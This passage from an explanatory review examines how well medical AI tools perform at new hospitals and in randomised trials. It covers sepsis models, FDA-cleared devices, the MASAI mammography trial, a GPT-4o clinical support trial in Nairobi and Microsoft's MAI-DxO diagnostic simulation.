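An AUC also depends on which patients are in the test. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England, after training it on about 250,000 earlier visits there. Its AUC was 0.89 under the sepsis definition used in training. But in 68% of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Few of these patients had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below the sick. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Easy cases like these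 probably explain some of the high scores at Emory and MetroHealth, where the typical visit lasted only a few hours. The AUC also ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three sepsis definitions that US hospitals and agencies use.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the general version, without local retraining, on 31,951 visits to three hospitals near Boston. The software ran silently, so its scores couldn't influence the doctors. The researchers first evaluated it in the usual way, using one score per visit. This was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole visit for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86, and there were six false alerts for every true one.

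This method makes the model look better than it is. If a patient sets off a false alarm on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, Monday's alarm isn't counted as false. Patients without sepsis also typically left after less than five hours, which gave them little time to set off an alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues instead tested, hour by hour, whether a high score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for every true one.

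Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this because it reduces the total number of alerts. In the Boston data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. A hospital has to decide whether fewer interruptions are worth some missed warnings.

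### Whether large pretrained models travel better

The hope behind foundation models for medicine is that training on images or records from many hospitals will make them depend less on the practices of any one hospital. It's an open question whether they lose less accuracy at a new site.

Pretraining alone does not prevent this shortcut. The network in the pneumonia study was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and still used the hospital as a clue. Pretraining on X-rays from a hundred hospitals might help more. But a developer still has to train the model on labelled images to detect pneumonia, and if most of the positive images come from one hospital, the model can still learn the shortcut. Zech and colleagues closed the gap between hospitals in their experiment by balancing the pneumonia rates, without adding any data.

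The variety of the training data may matter more than the amount. Paicon's *Why Medical AI Fails in the Real-World* (2026) reports that a model pretrained on tissue slides from many institutions performed strongly with fewer training images. Paicon sells access to such data, so this is weak evidence until others replicate the result. The article also cites a study by Campanella and colleagues as evidence that models trained on large datasets may still fail on patients from elsewhere.

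For health records, the new sepsis model allows a rough comparison because Epic built its general version with data from several health systems. In Boston, that version had an AUC of 0.86 per visit, within the range of the four systems that had retrained theirs. The hourly results look better for retraining. Dutta and colleagues' retrained model had an AUC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, compared with 0.62 for the general version in Boston, but the two teams calculated the figure differently and had different patients. None of these studies ran both versions on the same patients, which would show how much retraining adds.

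### The case for retraining at each hospital

A sepsis model's poor results elsewhere do not matter to a hospital that can retrain the model on local records and check it on local patients. Chekroud and colleagues accept a version of this argument, describing tests on later patients from the same population as a limited but practical way to avoid generalising from one setting to another. The Mass General Brigham study did this, training on patients from early 2023 and testing on patients from 2024, and found no decline in accuracy over its five and a half months.

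Hospitals need to test a sepsis tool on their own patients to set its alert threshold. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss most of its sepsis cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Yet Wong, Currey and colleagues write that hospitals commonly install these tools without doing any validation of their own.

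Retraining doesn't remove shortcuts, because they exist even within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different makers, and one department's images were stored with the colours inverted. A network could tell the two departments apart every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department). Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand. A model that relied on these differences between departments would pass a local test but make errors when the hospital bought new machines.

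Small hospitals also have too few cases to test or retrain a model reliably. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham group had 102 sepsis cases between them in the whole study. If a model caught 60% of those, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, and 102 cases are far too few to retrain a model with dozens of inputs. Such hospitals have to use a model built somewhere larger, so how well it works at a new site matters again.

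A tool's accuracy is harder to check once doctors are using it. Researchers usually identify sepsis from records partly by whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both for a patient who doesn't have sepsis, and the alert may then be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, though sepsis rates stayed the same after the new model was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small. Running a model first without showing doctors its alerts, as the two Boston-area studies did, avoids this problem but delays any benefit. It also can't show whether patients do better when doctors see the alerts, which requires a trial.

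A company planning a trial of a new drug can't retrain its model for the new sites. Only patients in earlier trials have taken the drug, so the new sites have no outcomes to learn from until the trial is over. A model that selects patients for the trial has to work on them without adjustment, and in the schizophrenia study only three of 20 models did better than chance under that condition.

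## Randomised trials of AI tools in patient care

A tool can predict accurately at a new hospital and still leave patients no better off. It helps a patient only if its prediction is right, a doctor or patient acts differently because of it, and the change in treatment improves the patient's health. A randomised trial can test all three conditions, while tests on stored data cover only the first. Few tools have been through a randomised trial. Most published trials report success, but only a handful measured whether patients ended up healthier.

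### From cleared device to trial

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States without large trials, but it can usually sell medical software without one. Most AI devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025:

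| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Main outcome was patients' health, such as deaths or quality of life | 3 | 0.2% |

These counts are probably too low, because the team found trials through links in the FDA's summary of each device and so missed any that the summary didn't mention, including those that began after clearance. About 62% of the studies were also observational, meaning researchers watched ordinary care without assigning anyone to a group, so at most 13 of the 34 were randomised. MedTech Dive reports an earlier count, which used a different method and found 22 devices tested in randomised trials. Even if the true number is several times higher, only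 a small share of the devices on sale have been tested this way.

According to Healthcare Dive, reviewers who screened 11,839 articles on AI found 39 that described randomised trials. Many of the others were probably not about tools meant for patients, so this proportion (0.3%) understates the share of such tools that reach a trial.

Some devices don't need a randomised trial. If a program only measures the size of a tumour on a scan, researchers can run it on scans that radiologists have already measured and compare the measurements, which is quicker than a trial and avoids differences between groups of patients. This may partly explain why Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only three of the 1,059 radiology devices to a trial. They also point to financial incentives. Investors reward a start-up for FDA clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not anyone has shown that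 it helps patients, so a trial mostly adds cost and risk for the company.

An untested program may already be in use at hundreds of hospitals, as the original Epic sepsis model was. For most AI tools, nobody knows whether they work, so it would be wrong to count them all as failures.

### What 86 trials found

The most detailed review of randomised trials is *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024). It covers trials published in English between January 2018 and November 2023 in which doctors or nurses used the AI in real care, and excludes simple risk scores such as those from logistic regression. Of the 86 trials, 70 (81%) had a favourable main result. In 65 of these, the tool was significantly better than the comparison, and in the other five, the trial showed that it was not worse by more than an agreed margin.

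| Type of main outcome | Trials | Favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, such as how many polyps doctors found | 46 | 35 (76%) |
| Management of care, such as time with blood sugar in the target range | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Patients' behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Doctors' decisions | 7 | 6 (86%) |

Most of the trials were small, with a median of 359 patients analysed. Of the 86, 54 (63%) took place at a single centre, which gives little evidence of how a tool would perform elsewhere. Thirty-seven tested gastroenterology software, and four groups ran 24 of those, so the 81% includes several tests of very similar programs by the same people.

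Later reviews haven't replaced this one, because their criteria were narrower. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* covers 54 randomised trials. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* covers 31, with 1,685,717 patients in total, or about 54,000 per trial on average, so a few of the trials must have been very large. Its pooled analysis included only 11 of the 31, too few to test whether unfavourable results had gone unpublished.

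### Why most trials can succeed when most tools do not

The 81% success rate covers only tools with trial results published in a journal. If the 34 devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues linked to a trial had the same success rate, about 28 would have a favourable result, or 2% of the 1,357 on sale. Developers choose which tools to test and have little reason to pay for a trial of one that did badly on their own data.

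Unpublished trials could raise the share of favourable results in the published record further. Suppose that researchers run 100 trials and 50 have a favourable result. If they publish 45 of the favourable trials but only 10 of the rest, 82% of the 55 published trials will be favourable. Nobody knows the real publication rates. Han and colleagues cite a search that found 627 registered AI trials, only nine of which could be readily matched to a published paper. Many of the trials were still running and registry entries often don't link to the paper, so the gap doesn't show how many results were withheld, but the number could be large.

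A trial's result also depends on the outcome it measures, and colonoscopy is the best-studied example. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any growths, called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the ones most likely to do so are called advanced adenomas. AI software marks possible polyps on the screen during the procedure. Han and colleagues cite a review of 21 trials of this software, in which it helped doctors find more polyps but did not significantly increase the number of advanced adenomas they found. The additional small polyps take time to remove and may never have become dangerous. AI lengthened procedures in 12 of the 32 gastroenterology trials that recorded time and shortened them in two.

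Diagnostic trials had the lowest share of favourable results, so the table doesn't support the idea that trials succeed because detection is an easy target. But the other kinds of outcome are often also indirect measures of health. In a trial listed in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, for example, an app that adapted its messages to each user raised the daily steps of adults with diabetes and depression by 19%, compared with 3.9% for an app that didn't adapt. More walking is probably good for them, but the trial had only 168 people and its main outcome was step count.

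### The mammography trial

MASAI, the Swedish trial of the program Transpara, has the strongest result of any trial described here. It randomly assigned 105,934 women, and its main outcome was interval cancer, meaning cancer found after a clear screening result. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the final rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI.

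That is about 82 interval cancers with AI compared with 93 without. A difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance, although AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presents it as a reduction. The data fit a true rate in the AI group from about 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial needed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. By the same calculation, it would have missed that target with three more interval cancers in the AI group.

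AI-supported screening cut the number of readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* adds that false positives did not increase.

The extra cancers are harder to interpret. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the AI group, 76 more than the 262 in the control group, yet the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so about 65 of the extra ones were not matched by cancers diagnosed in the control group during those two years. Doctors might have found some of them at the next screening, and finding these earlier could help. Others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without,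 but leaving out all 65 as harmless would lower the AI figure to about 77%.

The AI's predictions held up in MASAI, and radiologists used them well enough that one reader could safely replace two for most women. The trial didn't measure deaths, and it relies on earlier evidence that treating breast cancer sooner saves lives. On the outcomes it did measure, women did no worse and radiologists had far less work, which is a real benefit for a health service short of radiologists.

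### Chatbots alone and chatbots with people

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether that knowledge reaches people who ask for help. They gave 1,298 members of the UK public written descriptions of ten medical situations. Each person had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, such as calling a GP or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they liked, which for many meant an ordinary internet search.

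When the researchers gave the same situations directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The models were excellent at naming the condition on their own. The failure came in the conversation, where people often left out symptoms that the models needed and didn't always adopt the right answer when a model suggested it. But even on their own, the models chose the wrong action almost half the time, so a person who followed their advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong place.

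The participants in this randomised experiment weren't ill. Someone with real chest pain knows more about it than a written description contains, and has a stronger reason to keep asking questions. The models are also several generations old. A newer one might ask better questions and so lose less accuracy in the conversation. But a model that only knew more medicine would gain little on the first task, since these three already named a relevant condition nearly every time.

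### A language model in Kenyan clinics

A language model might do better with a trained user. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi owned by the company Penda Health. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. As an officer typed up a visit, GPT-4o read the notes and warned of possible mistakes, with a red alert for the most serious. Officers didn't have to ask for the advice and could ignore it.

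The researchers randomised the officers, 52 to work with the AI and 51 without it, because an officer who had used the tool would remember its advice when treating later patients without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. A panel of experts judged the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

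After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher. The raw and adjusted results probably differ because the two groups of officers were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the AI and 401 saw one without it, while at another the split was 90 to 585. Comparing patients within the same clinic is fairer, but the adjusted result could still be due to chance (p = 0.13), and the plausible range runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

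When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that they agreed with the diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high if the officer had used the AI, and the same was true for the treatment plan. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that the model cost to run, though the team looked at this only after the trial. Antibiotic prescribing for fever hardly changed, at 79% of feverish patients without the AI and 76% with it.

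The prediction mostly held. Experts rated about 92% of 1,000 reviewed red alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But the officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these visits, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The experts thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 71.6% of the visits.

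Ignored advice may not fully explain the result, because there was little room for improvement. About 98 in 100 patients did well without any AI, as people with coughs and fevers usually do. If the tool cut failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and even more if it randomised officers. This trial had fewer than half that number. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to study rare events such as death or hospital admission. Penda also audits its officers regularly, and a clinic that doesn't might gain more from the tool.

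University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* emphasises the better decisions, which are a real finding. But patients in the AI group did not have clearly fewer failures, as they should have if better notes and plans led to much better health. The trial rules out a large health benefit over two weeks but not a small one.

### Advice that changes nothing, and software that is wrong

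Han and colleagues describe a trial of software that picked out patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, who were at high risk of a stroke. Blood-thinning drugs prevent many of these strokes, so doctors only had to prescribe them, but the software did not increase new prescriptions. A higher AUC wouldn't have helped, because patients can't benefit from a correct warning if nobody acts on it.

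The response to a prediction can be improved, however. In another trial in the review, an AI system predicted which cancer patients were likely to die soon and prompted their oncologists to act, and the oncologists then had more conversations with them about what they wanted from their remaining care. In a third trial, patients with diabetes were more likely to go to an eye specialist if software told them their risk of eye disease immediately than if they had to wait for a clinician to grade the image. These trials differ in too many ways to prove that prompts or speed made the difference, but both affect what people do with a prediction rather than the prediction itself.

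Only one of the 86 trials found that the AI did significantly worse than its comparison. It tested a platform that diagnosed childhood cataracts, a clouding of the lens, in eye clinics at several centres in China. The platform's diagnosis was right for 87.4% of patients, compared with 99.1% for senior consultants, and its choice of treatment was right for 70.8%, compared with 96.7%. The platform took under three minutes per patient, while the consultants took eight and a half. It failed at prediction, which the AI tools in this section's other trials mostly got right, and it worked alone against specialists. In 58 of the 86 trials, the AI assisted a clinician who could overrule it, which makes a bad result less likely.

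### Simulated cases

In October 2026 Microsoft published results that look far better than those of most trials. Its system, MAI-DxO, works towards a diagnosis step by step, as a doctor does, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). It starts with limited information about a case, then asks questions and orders tests. Several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, argue about them and weigh the cost of each test before the system gives an answer (박, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, 2026).

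The hardest test used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO got 83% right. General physicians got 36% right with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without. On a set of more ordinary emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

The size of the system's advantage depends a lot on how the doctors had to work. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that, in an earlier version of the test, the system was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. In the new study it was 3.8 times as accurate as doctors without references and 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with them. 박 also cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians in the study were generalists, while hospitals normally send cases this hard to specialists or teams. For a hospital, the relevant comparison would be with those teams.

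Published cases also contain information that a clinic would have to gather itself, because a doctor has already examined the patient and written down what was relevant. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with real people.

All 304 patients were seriously ill, so the test can't show how often MAI-DxO would suspect a rare disease in somebody who is well. Suppose that one in 1,000 patients at a clinic has such a disease, and the system always finds it but also wrongly suspects it in 2% of the others. It would raise about 20 false alarms for each real case, and some of those people would have unnecessary biopsies or scans. MAI-DxO's actual false alarm rate could be much higher or lower than 2%.

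The simulation also ended with the diagnosis. It did not test whether a doctor would accept the AI's answer, which the officers in Nairobi often didn't, and no patient received treatment. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish patient outcomes. For rare diseases with no good treatment, a correct diagnosis may spare the patient further tests without changing the course of the illness.

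A simulation is still a sensible first step because it is cheap, puts nobody at risk, and can give every doctor and program exactly the same cases, which is impossible on a ward. A system that failed in simulation would not be worth testing in a trial. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of real patients in the emergency department and the hospital. If doctors there see the system's suggestions, the study can begin to measure how often they follow them. To find out whether patients do better, the researchers would have to run a randomised trial.
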